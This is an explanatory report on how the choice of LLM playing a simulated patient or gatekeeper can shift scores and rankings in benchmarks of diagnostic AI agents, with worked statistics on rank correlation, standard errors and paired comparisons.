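# LLM-Simulated Patients in Tests of Diagnostic Agents: Do the Results Hold When the Simulator Model Changes?

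## How does an LLM play the patient in a test of a diagnostic agent?

A diagnostic agent is an AI system that questions a patient, may order tests, and then names a disease. Most such agents run on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from large amounts of text and answers in text. In many published tests of these agents, another LLM plays the patient, with instructions to answer as the person in a written medical case. The system under test is the doctor agent, the LLM that answers it is the simulated patient, and the specific model in that role, such as GPT-4, is the simulator model. The doctor agent's score therefore depends on both its own model and the simulator model, although the test is meant to evaluate only the doctor agent.

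### Why someone has to answer

For years the usual test of medical AI was the exam question. A typical question from the US medical licensing exam opens with a vignette, a paragraph that gives the patient's age, complaint, history, examination findings and laboratory values. The examinee must then give the diagnosis. The writer of the vignette has already taken the history, chosen the facts that matter, put them into medical language and left out most of the rest. If the vignette mentions a recent flight, for example, the question doesn't test whether the examinee would have asked about travel. Dominic King, who heads the health unit at Microsoft AI, made the same point in KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026): "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary."

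There is some evidence that the missing skill, gathering information, matters. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) turned questions from MedQA, a collection of licensing-exam questions, into conversations in which the doctor agent has to gather the facts itself. A model's score on the original questions only weakly predicted its score in conversation, and in the worst case accuracy fell to less than a tenth of its original level. The exam questions supply all the relevant information, but in a sample of the conversations a GPT-4 doctor agent uncovered an average of 67% of it. The average was 72% in the cases it got right and 63% in the cases it got wrong. The difference between the two is fairly small, and a count of this sort cannot show that the missing facts caused the errors.

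A test of history-taking cannot use a fixed list of replies, because nobody knows in advance what the agent will ask or how it will word the question, and each question depends on the previous answer. Medical schools have handled this problem for decades with standardised patients, people trained to play the same case in the same way for every examinee. They are now a standard part of the Objective Structured Clinical Examination, a series of timed encounters. Google's researchers used the same method to test AMIE, a conversational diagnostic system. In their study, published by Tu and colleagues in *Nature* in 2025, trained actors played patients over text chat and consulted both AMIE and primary care physicians.

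Actors cost money and get tired. Testing eleven models on 215 cases, the size of AgentClinic's main case set, takes 2,365 conversations, and a developer will want to repeat the test with every new version. An LLM can play the patient in all of them. Standardised patients are trained so that every examinee meets much the same patient. When an LLM plays the role, that consistency depends on how one model interprets a case sheet.

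### One encounter in AgentClinic

AgentClinic is an open benchmark, and its set-up is simple enough to follow from start to finish. Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2024), in *AgentClinic*, the original preprint, compared seven LLMs in the doctor's role; the journal version has eleven, along with three human physicians. To prepare a case, the researchers had GPT-4 sort an exam question into a structured file, which they then checked by hand. Different parts of the file go to four different LLM agents:

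- The patient agent has the symptoms and the medical history. It does not have the diagnosis.
- The measurement agent has the examination findings and test results, and returns the ones that the doctor agent requests, such as an electrocardiogram or a chest X-ray.
- The doctor agent starts with almost nothing: a one-line objective, for example to evaluate a patient with chest pain, palpitations and shortness of breath.
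- The moderator has the correct diagnosis and plays no part until the end.

The doctor agent gets 20 interactions. Each question to the patient and each test request uses one, so an agent that orders many tests can ask fewer questions. After the last interaction, it must give a diagnosis in its own words. The moderator compares this with the correct diagnosis and answers only yes or no to whether the two are the same disease. This takes some judgement, since "PE" has to count as pulmonary embolism. The score is the share of cases where the moderator answers yes.

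With GPT-4 as the patient throughout, scores on the main case set ranged from 4.5% for Llama 2 70B to 62.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old models. GPT-4 scored 52% as the doctor agent. Its score fell to 25% when Schmidgall and colleagues cut its limit to ten interactions, partly because it sometimes gave no diagnosis, and to 43% when they raised the limit to 30.

A diagnosis can depend heavily on one reply, as this invented case illustrates. The correct diagnosis is pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The patient's sheet describes a 34-year-old woman who has had chest pain since yesterday. She flew home from Singapore four days ago and has had a sore left calf since. The doctor agent asks what the pain is like, and the simulated patient replies that it is sharp and worse on breathing in. The agent asks about fever and cough, and the patient reports a slight cough but no fever.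 The agent then asks about recent travel or long periods of sitting. The patient answers, "I flew back from Singapore on Sunday, and my left calf has been sore ever since." The agent orders a CT scan of the lung arteries, the measurement agent reports a clot, and the doctor agent makes the correct diagnosis.

A different simulator model given the same sheet could answer the travel question with "No, nothing unusual, just work," perhaps because it missed the line about the flight or did not treat four days ago as recent. The doctor agent might then order an ordinary chest X-ray, which comes back normal, and diagnose pleurisy after a viral infection. The moderator would answer no, although only the model playing the patient had changed between the two runs. A doctor agent that routinely asks about leg pain might have found the clot with either patient, so a bad reply may not affect every agent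 equally.

### A gatekeeper in place of a patient

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft describe a variant in which no model role-plays a patient. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench). The doctor agent reads a summary of two or three sentences, then sends questions and test orders to a single model, the gatekeeper, which stands in for both the patient and the laboratory. The gatekeeper has the entire case file, including the final diagnosis, and replies in clinical language, like a medical record that can be queried.

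Physicians designed the gatekeeper's rules. The gatekeeper may release only what a clinician could learn from the question asked or the test ordered, must not interpret results or give hints, and refuses vague requests. It withholds any finding that would settle the diagnosis until the agent orders the exact test that would reveal it. When the agent gives its final diagnosis, a separate judge model scores it from 1 to 5 against a rubric that physicians wrote, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. In the preprint, the gatekeeper and judge were OpenAI's o4-mini and o3, respectively.

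The gatekeeper is also designed to make up findings. In pilot runs, physicians and LLMs kept asking for details that the published cases did not contain. The reply "Not Available" hinted that they were no longer following the steps the real doctors took. So Nori and colleagues had the gatekeeper generate a plausible result instead, consistent with the rest of the case and with no sign that it was synthetic. A panel of physicians checked 508 replies, real and synthetic, for leaks and other rule-breaking. They flagged eight, but agreed after discussion that none gave the diagnosis away. This is good evidence that o4-mini kept to the rules, but not that another model would have made up the same findings under those rules.

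One transcript in the preprint illustrates how much made-up findings can matter. The patient is a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling, and labels added for the reader mark each reply as real or synthetic. Of the fifteen answers to questions about her history, nine are synthetic. At that point the doctor agent's leading suspicion is IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that thickens and scars tissue, and it orders a blood test for IgG4. The gatekeeper generates a value of 62 milligrams per decilitre, which is in the normal range. The agent then moves IgG4-related disease down to third on its list and puts Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which immune cells called histiocytes build up in the tissues, at the top. The results of the biopsy and bone X-rays that follow are also synthetic, and both fit Erdheim-Chester disease.

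This single case may not be typical. The gatekeeper can see the final diagnosis, so most of the findings it invents probably point towards the right answer. Still, a model that generated a slightly raised IgG4 would have kept the agent on its original line of investigation for at least another round.

### What rests on these tests

The doctor agent in that transcript was the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). It has one LLM play a panel of five doctors: one keeps a ranked list of suspected diseases, one picks tests, one argues against the leading theory, one watches the cost and one checks for errors. *Science* published MAI-DxO's results on SDBench in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the complex journal cases. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks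 and online references, and 22% without. On a second set of more ordinary emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. Microsoft AI announced the results in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), and a study with patients at a Boston hospital is to follow.

Neither the 2025 preprint nor the project page reports a run with another model as the gatekeeper, so they don't show whether those figures would change. On the project page, *SDBench*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe the gatekeeper and the judge as fixed by the chosen configuration, with only the doctor agent under test. Fixing them is sensible because everyone then faces the same gatekeeper. In the preprint, that included 21 physicians, who typed their questions into a chat window and got answers from the same model. But a common gatekeeper may still suit one kind of questioner better than another. Clipped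 clinical replies and refusals of vague requests could hinder a family doctor more than an LLM, or the reverse.

A different gatekeeper seems very unlikely to eliminate the gap of 47 percentage points between MAI-DxO and physicians with references, but it could matter for smaller gaps. In the preprint, o3 alone scored 78.6%, and MAI-DxO running on o3 with no limit on its test budget scored 81.9%. That difference was not statistically significant, and a modest change in the gatekeeper's replies could plausibly erase or double it. Developers choosing between rival agents will mostly see gaps of this size.

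### Four things that can change

When two tests of the same doctor agent disagree, the simulator model is only one possible reason. Four parts of the test are easy to confuse:

| Part of the test | AgentClinic, main comparison | SDBench, 2025 preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator model: the LLM that answers | GPT-4 | o4-mini |
| Simulator design: prompt, case sheet, persona, rules on disclosure | Plays a patient who has symptoms and history but no diagnosis | Answers from the full case file, under physicians' rules, and fills gaps with synthetic findings |
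| Judge: the model or person that scores the result | An LLM that answers yes or no | o3 with a five-point rubric |
| Case set | 215 cases from licensing-exam questions | 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* |

The case set, the simulator's design and the moderator can each change a score independently. Schmidgall and colleagues tested GPT-4 as the doctor agent in the same configuration on two case sets, and its accuracy fell from 52% on the first to 34% on the second, which was drawn from hospital records. They also changed the simulator's design by instructing the patient to act out cognitive biases, such as being convinced from reading online that it has a particular disease. With instructions like this, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 52% to 48%. They did not test how much the results depend on the moderator's model or prompt, but a more lenient moderator could raise every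 score even if the conversations stayed the same.

To isolate the effect of the simulator model, a researcher has to do a patient swap, which means rerunning the test with another LLM as the patient while keeping the design, judge, cases and doctor agents the same. In AgentClinic, a researcher can swap the patient without changing the measurement agent, and Schmidgall and colleagues did this on a small scale, with two doctor agents. In SDBench, swapping the gatekeeper changes both the patient and the laboratory, so the cause of any difference is harder to trace.

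From a single run with one simulator model, people conclude that an agent is right in some percentage of cases, that it beats physicians, or that it beats a rival by three points. Most users of these benchmarks assume that such conclusions don't depend on the simulator model. Rerunning the test with only that model changed can show which of them hold. It can't show whether simulated patients answer as real people do, since two models may share the same faults.

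## How can the model behind the patient change the doctor agent's result?

A simulator model can affect a diagnosis only through the patient's replies. Given the same prompt and case sheet, one model's patient may say too much and another's too little. The patient may also invent facts, use medical jargon, drop the difficult personality in its script, or phrase answers in a way that doctor agents from the same model family understand especially well. If such a habit raises or lowers every doctor agent's score by about the same amount, it causes a score shift and the ranking stays the same. If it helps some agents more than others, it is an agent-by-simulator interaction and can change which agent ranks first.

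Most experiments on these habits changed the simulator's design but kept the same model. They show how a certain kind of reply affects the doctor agent's score. Fewer studies have examined whether a particular model tends to reply that way.

### Volunteering too much

An LLM playing a patient tends to be helpful, so it may recite much of its case sheet when the doctor agent asks what is wrong. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) lists oversharing as one of the two most common problems with simulated patients. When the patient overshares, the doctor agent can get the decisive fact without asking for it, which makes the test more like an exam question that supplies the facts up front.

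Liao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator*, found that doctor models could exploit this: by repeating vague questions, they got more information out of the patient. The State Aware Patient Simulator (SAPS) closes that route by limiting what the model that writes the reply can see. It handles each message from the doctor agent in three steps:

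- A state tracker, itself an LLM, classifies the message. It decides whether the doctor is asking, advising or doing something else, whether the message is specific or vague, and whether the case sheet contains an answer.
- A memory bank picks out the relevant lines of the sheet, but only for a specific question that has an answer there. It also supplies a rule for that type of message, such as asking a vague doctor to be more precise.
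- A response generator writes the reply from those lines, the rule and the conversation so far.

To test patients, Liao and colleagues took 50 real hospital cases and had GPT-4 play both sides for ten rounds per case. Human reviewers then corrected the answers and the message types. This produced 4,000 test questions, and six measures score the replies:

| Measure | What a good patient does |
|---|---|
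| Accuracy | Gives the full answer when the sheet contains one |
| Passive | Adds nothing beyond that answer |
| Cautious | Reveals nothing from the sheet when the question has no answer there |
| Honest | Denies things that the sheet does not mention |
| Guidance | Asks for a more specific question when the doctor is vague |
| Focus | Steers the doctor back when the conversation leaves the consultation |

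People acting as patients took the same test. SAPS came closer to them than the other simulators did, and it improved on plain GPT-4 on all six measures. Its scores also varied less from round to round than the human actors' scores, which is useful in a test but hardly evidence of realism. The scoring is also fairly crude because it counts word overlap with the case sheet and looks for words from fixed lists, so a patient that recites the record does well.

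A patient that overshares should help some doctor agents more than others, because agents differ widely in how specific their questions are. In Liao and colleagues' hospital cases, 94% of Qianwen's questions were specific, compared with 50% of InternLM's. A patient that answers vague questions in full would therefore help InternLM far more often. All scores would probably rise and move closer together, with the weakest questioners gaining most.

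Simulated patients who disclose more are not always easier to diagnose, however. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) asked two psychology experts to interview psychiatric patients simulated by GPT-5.6 Terra. One design gave the model the raw case and an instruction to role-play, and the experts flagged excessive disclosure in 11 of 30 interviews. The other gave it a structured profile with a rule for when each fact may come out, and the count fell to 3 of 30. The experts' first diagnosis was right in 24 interviews with the first design and 29 with the second. The reduced disclosure may not be the reason for the improvement, because the model that wrote the profiles knew the diagnosis and could have added cues.

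*ClinVerse* (2026) cut the rate of arbitrary disclosure from 47.2% to 5.7% by withholding privileged evidence from the model that speaks as the patient and checking each reply. Such a strict design probably also leaves less room for simulator models to differ from one another.

### Answering too briefly, or echoing the question

In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) built simulated patients at Google to train a doctor agent. Their patient keeps replies under about 50 words and answers only the first question when the doctor asks several at once. In one sample conversation, the agent asks a woman with swollen lips, in a single message, whether she has any allergies and whether anyone in her family has had unexplained swelling. She mentions only a penicillin allergy. The agent never gets the family history, although an inherited form of the condition is on its final list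 of possibilities. It still correctly diagnoses a reaction to her blood pressure pill.

The patient's terseness here is a deliberate rule, but a model that tends to give short answers would have much the same effect. An agent that asks several questions at once misses the answers to the later ones, which doesn't happen if it asks them one at a time. But asking one at a time uses more turns, which is a problem when turns are strictly limited.

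Luo, Jiang and Wu (2026) tested a more extreme version in *MedDialBench*, running five doctor models through 85 cases with patients who misbehaved in controlled ways. When the patient withheld facts, diagnostic accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points for Qwen 3.5 Plus and by 14.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Asking questions for longer helped the doctor models recover the missing facts. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 normally keep asking for 17 or 18 turns, and with a patient who was both withholding and domineering, the share of key facts they collected fell by 12 to 14 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini usually stop after 9 to 11 turns, and their share fell by 16 to 18 points. Diagnostic accuracy followed this pattern less closely. When the patient only withheld facts, DeepSeek lost more accuracy than Claude did.

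Echoing is harder to assess. In a sample conversation from SAPS, the doctor agent asks a patient with a lump on the ear about water in the ear, frequent cleaning and injuries. The patient denies all three in nearly the same words. Its instructions are to deny, or express uncertainty about, anything missing from the sheet, so the reply may mean only that nobody recorded these things. The doctor agent can't distinguish such a denial from a real negative finding. A thorough agent collects more of these uninformative denials because it asks more questions.

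An echo that agrees with the agent could do more damage. If the agent asks whether the pain spreads to the left arm and the patient repeats that it does, the agent has confirmed its own guess. Agents that ask leading questions would be most affected. Liao and colleagues did not count echoes, so how often either kind occurs, and how much it changes the agent's result, is unknown.

### Inventing facts that the case sheet lacks

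No case sheet covers every question, and models differ in how they fill the gaps. *PATIENTSIM* (Kyung, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models the same prompt and emergency department profiles, and allowed them to improvise. The share of informative sentences containing information that was not in the profile ranged from 32% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 49% for Llama 3.1 8B. Only 1.9% to 6.1% of the sentences that touched on the profile contradicted it, and the small models produced the most contradictions.

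An LLM judge rated the improvised details as highly plausible for every model, with scores between 3.86 and 3.96 out of 4. Changing the simulator model could still change the doctor agent's result, because two plausible answers can suggest different diseases, as with the invented IgG4 result in SDBench.

In *MedDialBench*, one script had the patient fabricate symptoms to mislead the doctor, which is close to a worst case. All five doctor models became significantly less accurate, losing between 18.8 and 30.6 percentage points. The patient still disclosed nearly as many true facts as before, so the false ones caused the damage. The gap between the best and worst models narrowed from 21.2 points to 14.1, and Gemini fell from first place to second, behind GPT-5.4. The other three kept their order. GPT-5.4's lead was about three cases out of 85, which is weak evidence that the best model changed,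 but the unequal losses suggest an interaction between the patient's script and the doctor model.

One case shows where the inequality can come from. The patient has neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a dangerous reaction to antipsychotic drugs, with fever, rigidity and confusion. The simulated patient, instructed to fabricate, adds a pounding headache and a sore neck, which together with the fever look like meningitis. Claude asks about medication, learns of the antipsychotic haloperidol and gets the diagnosis right, while Gemini and GPT-5.4 never ask about medication.

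Accidental inventions are probably milder than these, and they may even help the doctor agent. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, studied gatekeepers like the one in SDBench, which generate laboratory results that the record lacks. When a real patient's result was normal but most people with the disease have an abnormal one, a gatekeeper with the full history and the diagnosis generated the typical abnormal result 61% of the time. A gatekeeper with only the patient's sex and main complaint did so 39% of the time.

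This made a difference only to an agent that used the test results. In 175 cases that depend on laboratory tests, the larger of two doctor agents scored 4 percentage points higher with the better-informed gatekeeper, while the smaller one, which made little use of the results, showed no such gain. Zhu and colleagues chose this subset after the main test, so the figure is tentative. Still, it seems right that an invented fact can affect only an agent that elicits it and acts on it.

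A patient model can also replace real facts with invented ones. *MedKGEval* (Yu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used a separate director model to give the patient model relevant facts from a medical database. Without the director, the share of the patient's utterances that matched the database fell from 95% to 60% in diagnosis cases. The correctness score of the doctor model, DeepSeek-R1, fell from 48.88% to 37.62%. The comparison included only one doctor model, so it doesn't show whether other models' scores would fall as much.

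### Leaking the diagnosis or talking like a doctor

The most direct way for a simulated patient to leak the diagnosis is to name the disease. This seems to be rare where designers have checked for it. For *ClinDEF* (2025), five clinicians reviewed 200 simulated cases and found no direct disclosure of the diagnosis in 99% of them.

Vocabulary is a subtler problem. Someone with a bleeding stomach ulcer might complain of black, sticky stools. If the simulated patient instead reports "melena", the medical term, the doctor agent no longer has to recognise the symptom as a clinical sign.

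Zhu and colleagues measured a closely related effect in written case text instead of patient speech. Four LLMs correctly diagnosed 25.4% of emergency admissions from records made at arrival, 39.7% of the same admissions from LLM-written summaries like those used in benchmarks, and 45.3% from the histories in discharge letters. Deleting disease names left these gaps unchanged, because other words that hinted at the diagnosis, such as "melena", remained. Part of the improvement over arrival records is legitimate, since those records lack the history a doctor would take at the bedside.

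Six interactive agents also scored higher with the telltale texts, by an average of 7.2 percentage points with the summaries. Their ranking barely changed. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings with a maximum of 1, was 0.87, which for six agents without ties means that one of the fifteen pairs switched order. A simulated patient's use of clinical vocabulary should therefore mostly raise agents' scores without reordering them. The ranking is likely to change more where agents differ widely in how well they translate lay language, because those that translate it poorly have more to gain.

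Changing the simulator model can alter the patient's wording more when the design leaves more of the phrasing to the model. *DIPSY* (2026), a test of psychiatric interviewing, limits the model's choices by preparing an everyday description of every item in the patient's profile. The simulator first identifies which item the question is about, and if no item matches, it expresses uncertainty or denies the symptom. In *ResidencyRL*, the model has to adjust its vocabulary to the patient's education, so that someone with little medical knowledge speaks of "the little white heart pill" and not of atenolol. SAPS keeps the record's own wording, so its patient with the ear lump recites MRI findings in a radiologist's terms.

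### Failing to play a difficult patient

Some tests deliberately make the patient difficult to see whether a doctor agent can cope. Luo and colleagues divide this behaviour into five dimensions, each with a cooperative baseline and two levels of severity. The last column shows the average change in accuracy across the five doctor models, in percentage points.

| Dimension | Milder level | Extreme level | Change at extreme level |
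|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Contradicts itself occasionally | Fabricates symptoms | −22.4 |
| Cognition | Partly understands the illness | Denies it completely | −10.3 |
| Disclosure | Reluctant | Withholds facts | −9.9 |
| Attitude | Impatient | Domineering | −8.2 |
| Expression | Vague | Incoherent | +2.4 |

The small gain in the last row isn't significant, but it probably occurred because the incoherent patient rambled and revealed slightly more facts.

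These figures are meaningful only if the simulated patient behaves as instructed. To choose a simulator model, Luo and colleagues had four candidates play a patient with all five dimensions at the extreme level. They checked for nine behaviours, such as concealing night sweats at first, admitting to a neck lump under questioning, and getting the timeline wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 showed all nine, Qwen3-Max six, Gemini 3 Pro five and GPT-5.1 two. GPT-5.1 withheld some facts but otherwise played a cooperative, slightly reserved patient. The best of four smaller models showed five of the nine behaviours.

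The pilot had only two cases, one of lymphoma and one of haemorrhoids. The scores are for the lymphoma case, and Luo and colleagues describe the haemorrhoids case as consistent. A difference between five and six is not meaningful on this scale, but the gap between nine and two is hard to attribute to chance. It might still narrow with more cases or with a prompt written for GPT-5.1. In the main experiment, according to an LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.5 showed all the required behaviour in 94% of 70 conversations with a difficult patient.

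If a simulated patient doesn't act out the difficult behaviour in its script, the doctor agent looks robust because it gets credit for coping with behaviour it never met. This can also change how agents rank. In an invented example, agent A correctly diagnoses 80% of cooperative patients and 70% of difficult ones, while agent B diagnoses 85% and 60%. If the patient always follows the script, A wins the test of difficult patients by 70% to 60%. If the patient turns cooperative in four conversations out of five, A scores 78% and B scores 80%, so B wrongly appears to be the better choice for difficult patients. Weak acting therefore raises all the scores, especially for agents whose accuracy drops most with difficult patients.

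Other comparisons also suggest that some models play patients better than others. Kyung and colleagues asked an LLM judge to rate how well eight models played assigned personas. For a highly confused patient, the ratings ranged from 2.5 to the maximum of 4. Most of the models struggled to be impatient or distrustful, which Kyung and colleagues suggest may be because safety training discourages hostile replies. However, for *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two senior physicians audited 32 conversations and found that the patient kept to its difficult personas instead of becoming cooperative.

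### Phrasing that suits doctor agents of the same family

An LLM that judges texts tends to prefer its own, which is called self-preference. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that the better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it favoured them. The self-preference hypothesis for simulated patients is that a doctor agent may also do better in dialogue when a model from its own family plays the patient.

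A bias found in LLM judges may not carry over to doctor agents, because judging and diagnosing are very different tasks. A judge compares texts and picks the better one, so a preference for a familiar style directly affects its verdict. A doctor agent receives one reply and has to work out what is wrong with the patient. It may process familiar phrasing a little more easily, but preferring the wording won't help it determine whether the patient has a clot in the lung.

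Shared expectations about a disease are a more plausible way for the patient model to affect the result. When a patient model fills a gap in the case sheet, it invents a detail based on what it has learned about the disease. If the doctor model has learned much the same things, that detail will fit its expectations. Similarity between the models could also hurt the result. If neither model treats a flight four days ago as relevant, the flight won't come up in the conversation.

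Same-family pairings are common. In *ResidencyRL*, Gemini 3.5 Flash plays the patient, the doctor agent starts from the same model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro grades the result. Training raised the agent's diagnostic accuracy with adversarial patients from 81% to 88%. The agent is a Gemini model both before and after training, so any family advantage should roughly cancel out in that comparison. But only the trained agent had practised with this patient simulator, so familiarity with it could explain some of the gain. The trained agent also improved on AgentClinic and other outside tests, which suggests that it learned more than how this simulator behaves.

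Luo and colleagues chose older models for the patient and the judge so that neither would also appear as a doctor. But the patient, Claude Opus 4.5, was from the same family as one of the doctors, Claude Opus 4.6. That doctor ranked third of five with cooperative patients. Because the study used only one patient model, we can't tell whether it would have ranked second or fourth with a different patient model.

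A family effect would be an interaction, because it would help one agent and not its rivals. To detect it, researchers have to pair doctor agents with patients, drawing both from several model families, and check whether same-family pairs do better than expected from how strong each doctor is and how easy each patient is across all the pairings.

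## Why does a stable ranking matter, and how is it measured?

Most people consult a benchmark to compare agents. A hospital choosing among three diagnostic agents wants the best one, and a developer with a new version wants to show that it beats the old one. Both need the better agent to get the higher score. A score shift affects neither comparison, because it changes every agent's score by about the same amount.

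Rankings have been more stable than scores elsewhere in machine learning. When researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard image recognition benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed but their order did not, according to *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025). *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recommends reading ImageNet scores as a ranking, because models that do well on ImageNet also tend to do well on other image benchmarks, but their error rates don't carry over.

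*Position* points out, however, that rankings are stable only among models that learned from the same data, so a comparison between people and models may not carry over to another test. The image benchmarks are therefore little help in judging whether MAI-DxO would still outperform physicians with a different gatekeeper.

### When the order is not enough

Benchmarks also inform decisions about whether a system is ready to use at all. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about tests in which models issue commands to other software. Suppose a health authority requires a diagnostic agent to be right in at least 55% of a set of hard cases. An agent that scores 60% with one simulator model and 50% with another would pass with one and fail with the other, even if it ranked first with both.

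The size of the gap between agents can also matter. If the best agent costs ten times as much as the runner-up, a buyer might pay for a lead of ten points but not two. If switching to a different simulated patient changes three agents' scores from 60, 50 and 40 to 52, 50 and 48, the ranking stays the same, but the buyer's decision could change.

### Splitting a score into its parts

A simple equation separates the effects that can reorder agents from those that can't:

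score = overall mean + agent + simulator + agent-by-simulator interaction + case effects + noise

- **Overall mean:** the average over all doctor agents, simulator models and cases.
- **Agent:** how far one doctor agent's average lies above or below the overall mean. This is what the benchmark is supposed to measure.
- **Simulator:** how much easier or harder one simulator model makes the test for all agents alike. Differences in this term are score shifts.
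- **Agent-by-simulator interaction:** how much better or worse an agent does with a particular simulator model than the first three terms predict.
- **Case effects:** some cases are hard for everyone, some are hard for one agent in particular, and some simulator models play certain cases badly.
- **Noise:** whatever changes when someone reruns the same agent with the same simulator model on the same case.

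Here is an invented example with three doctor agents and three simulated patients that differ only in their simulator model. It assumes enough cases and reruns for case effects and noise to average out.

| Doctor agent | Patient X | Patient Y | Patient Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 | 48 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 52 |
| C | 40 | 30 | 38 |
| Average | 50 | 40 | 46 |

Every agent loses 10 points from X to Y, a pure score shift that leaves the order as A, B, C. From X to Z, the average falls by only 4 points, but A loses 12, B gains 2 and C loses 2, so B now ranks first.

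The equation shows how much of A's score with patient X is due to the pairing. The overall mean over patients X and Z is 48. A's own average is 54, so its agent effect is +6. The average with patient X is 50, so the simulator effect is +2. The mean and the two effects add up to 56, but A scored 60, which leaves an interaction of +4. The same calculation for B with patient X gives an interaction of −3. Averaged over the two patients, A leads B by 3 points. The interaction adds 7 points to that lead with X and subtracts 7 with Z, so A leads by 10 points with X and trails by 4 with Z. A benchmark that used only patient X would report the 10-point lead, and no one could tell from its results that 7 of those points came from the choice of patient.

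Percentages slightly blur the distinction between a shift and an interaction. An agent at 95% can't gain ten points from an easier patient, so an easier patient narrows the gaps between the top agents even if it helps every agent in the same way.

### Rho and tau

Researchers usually summarise the agreement between two rankings with one of two correlations. Both equal 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other.

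Spearman's rho uses the difference d between an agent's two ranks. With n agents and no ties, rho is 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)). Between patients X and Z, agent A drops from first to second, B rises from second to first, and C stays third. The squared differences are 1, 1 and 0, so rho is 1 − (6 × 2) / (3 × 8) = 0.5.

*Compute Correlation among Rankings*, a slide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes Kendall's tau as the number of pairwise swaps that turn one ranking into the other, relative to the number possible. Three agents form three pairs. The rankings from patients X and Z agree on two pairs (A above C, B above C) and disagree on one (A and B), so tau is (2 − 1) / 3 = 1/3.

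Tau is easier to interpret because it converts directly into the share of pairs that switched order. A tau of 0.9 means that 5% did. Neither measure accounts for the size of the gaps between scores, so a reversal between two agents half a point apart counts as much as one between agents 40 points apart. With only three agents, neither measure is very informative, since two random orders match perfectly one time in six.

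### How chance alone reorders agents

A test has a limited number of cases, and luck affects the result on each, so an agent's score can differ from its true success rate. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. For an agent with a true success rate p, tested once on each of n cases, it is √(p × (1 − p) / n). With 50 cases and a true rate of 30%, that is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points. The agent's score will fall between about 17% and 43% in 95 of 100 such tests.

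The difference between two agents' scores is noisier than either score alone, because both contain errors. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is 6.5 × √2, or about 9 points. Two equally good agents would then finish at least ten points apart about one time in three.

Suppose that one agent's true rate is 33% and the other's is 30%. If all cases are equally hard, the weaker agent scores higher in about a third of tests with 50 cases. If someone runs the test twice and changes nothing, the agents' order reverses about two times in five. A researcher who changed the simulator model between those runs could easily attribute the reversal to that change.

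Published claims often rest on differences too small to distinguish from chance. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) examined benchmarks in which an LLM judge scores answers from 0 to 5. The smallest difference each benchmark could reliably detect ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points, but the median of 60 published improvements that Anand collected was 0.28 points.

Cases aren't equally hard in practice, and this matters for a patient swap. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the error into two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from varying answers to the same question. Suppose an agent solves half of its cases 10% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. Its average is still 30%, but if it reruns the same 50 cases, the standard error is 5.8 points instead of the 6.5 it would be if all cases were equally hard. If an agent always solved the same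 30% of cases and never solved the rest, its score would never change in a rerun, although it could still change with a different set of 50 cases.

A patient swap that uses the same cases with both simulated patients is affected mainly by the rerun part of the error. But a claim that a reversal would also occur on new cases must account for both parts.

### Comparing agents case by case

When two agents face the same cases, a paired comparison looks at the difference between them on each case, which removes much of the noise from case difficulty. In this invented example, agent A solves 17 of 50 cases and agent B solves 13:

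| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 10 | 7 |
| A wrong | 3 | 30 |

A leads by 8 points. Forty of the cases don't help to separate the agents, because both solved them or both failed. Only one agent solved each of the other ten, and A solved seven of them. The standard error of the lead is about 6 points when calculated from the differences on individual cases, and about 9 if the two scores are treated as independent. Either way, an 8-point lead on 50 cases could be luck.

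The gain from pairing can be large. Wang calculates it for a model that solves half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. Without pairing, another model's score has to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With pairing, 8 points are enough, and averaging over many attempts at each problem reduces this to between 2 and 4. Wang also found that, across many LLM tests with one attempt per question, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single model's score. This may not hold exactly for diagnostic conversations, but it is a reasonable first guess.

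The paired bootstrap produces an error range without a formula. A computer draws 50 cases at random from the original 50, with repeats allowed, so some cases may appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn case includes the results of both agents. The computer calculates A's lead in this new set, repeats the process several thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the leads. The same method works for rankings if each case includes the results of all the agents. The computer can then count how often each agent finishes first or measure how much tau varies.

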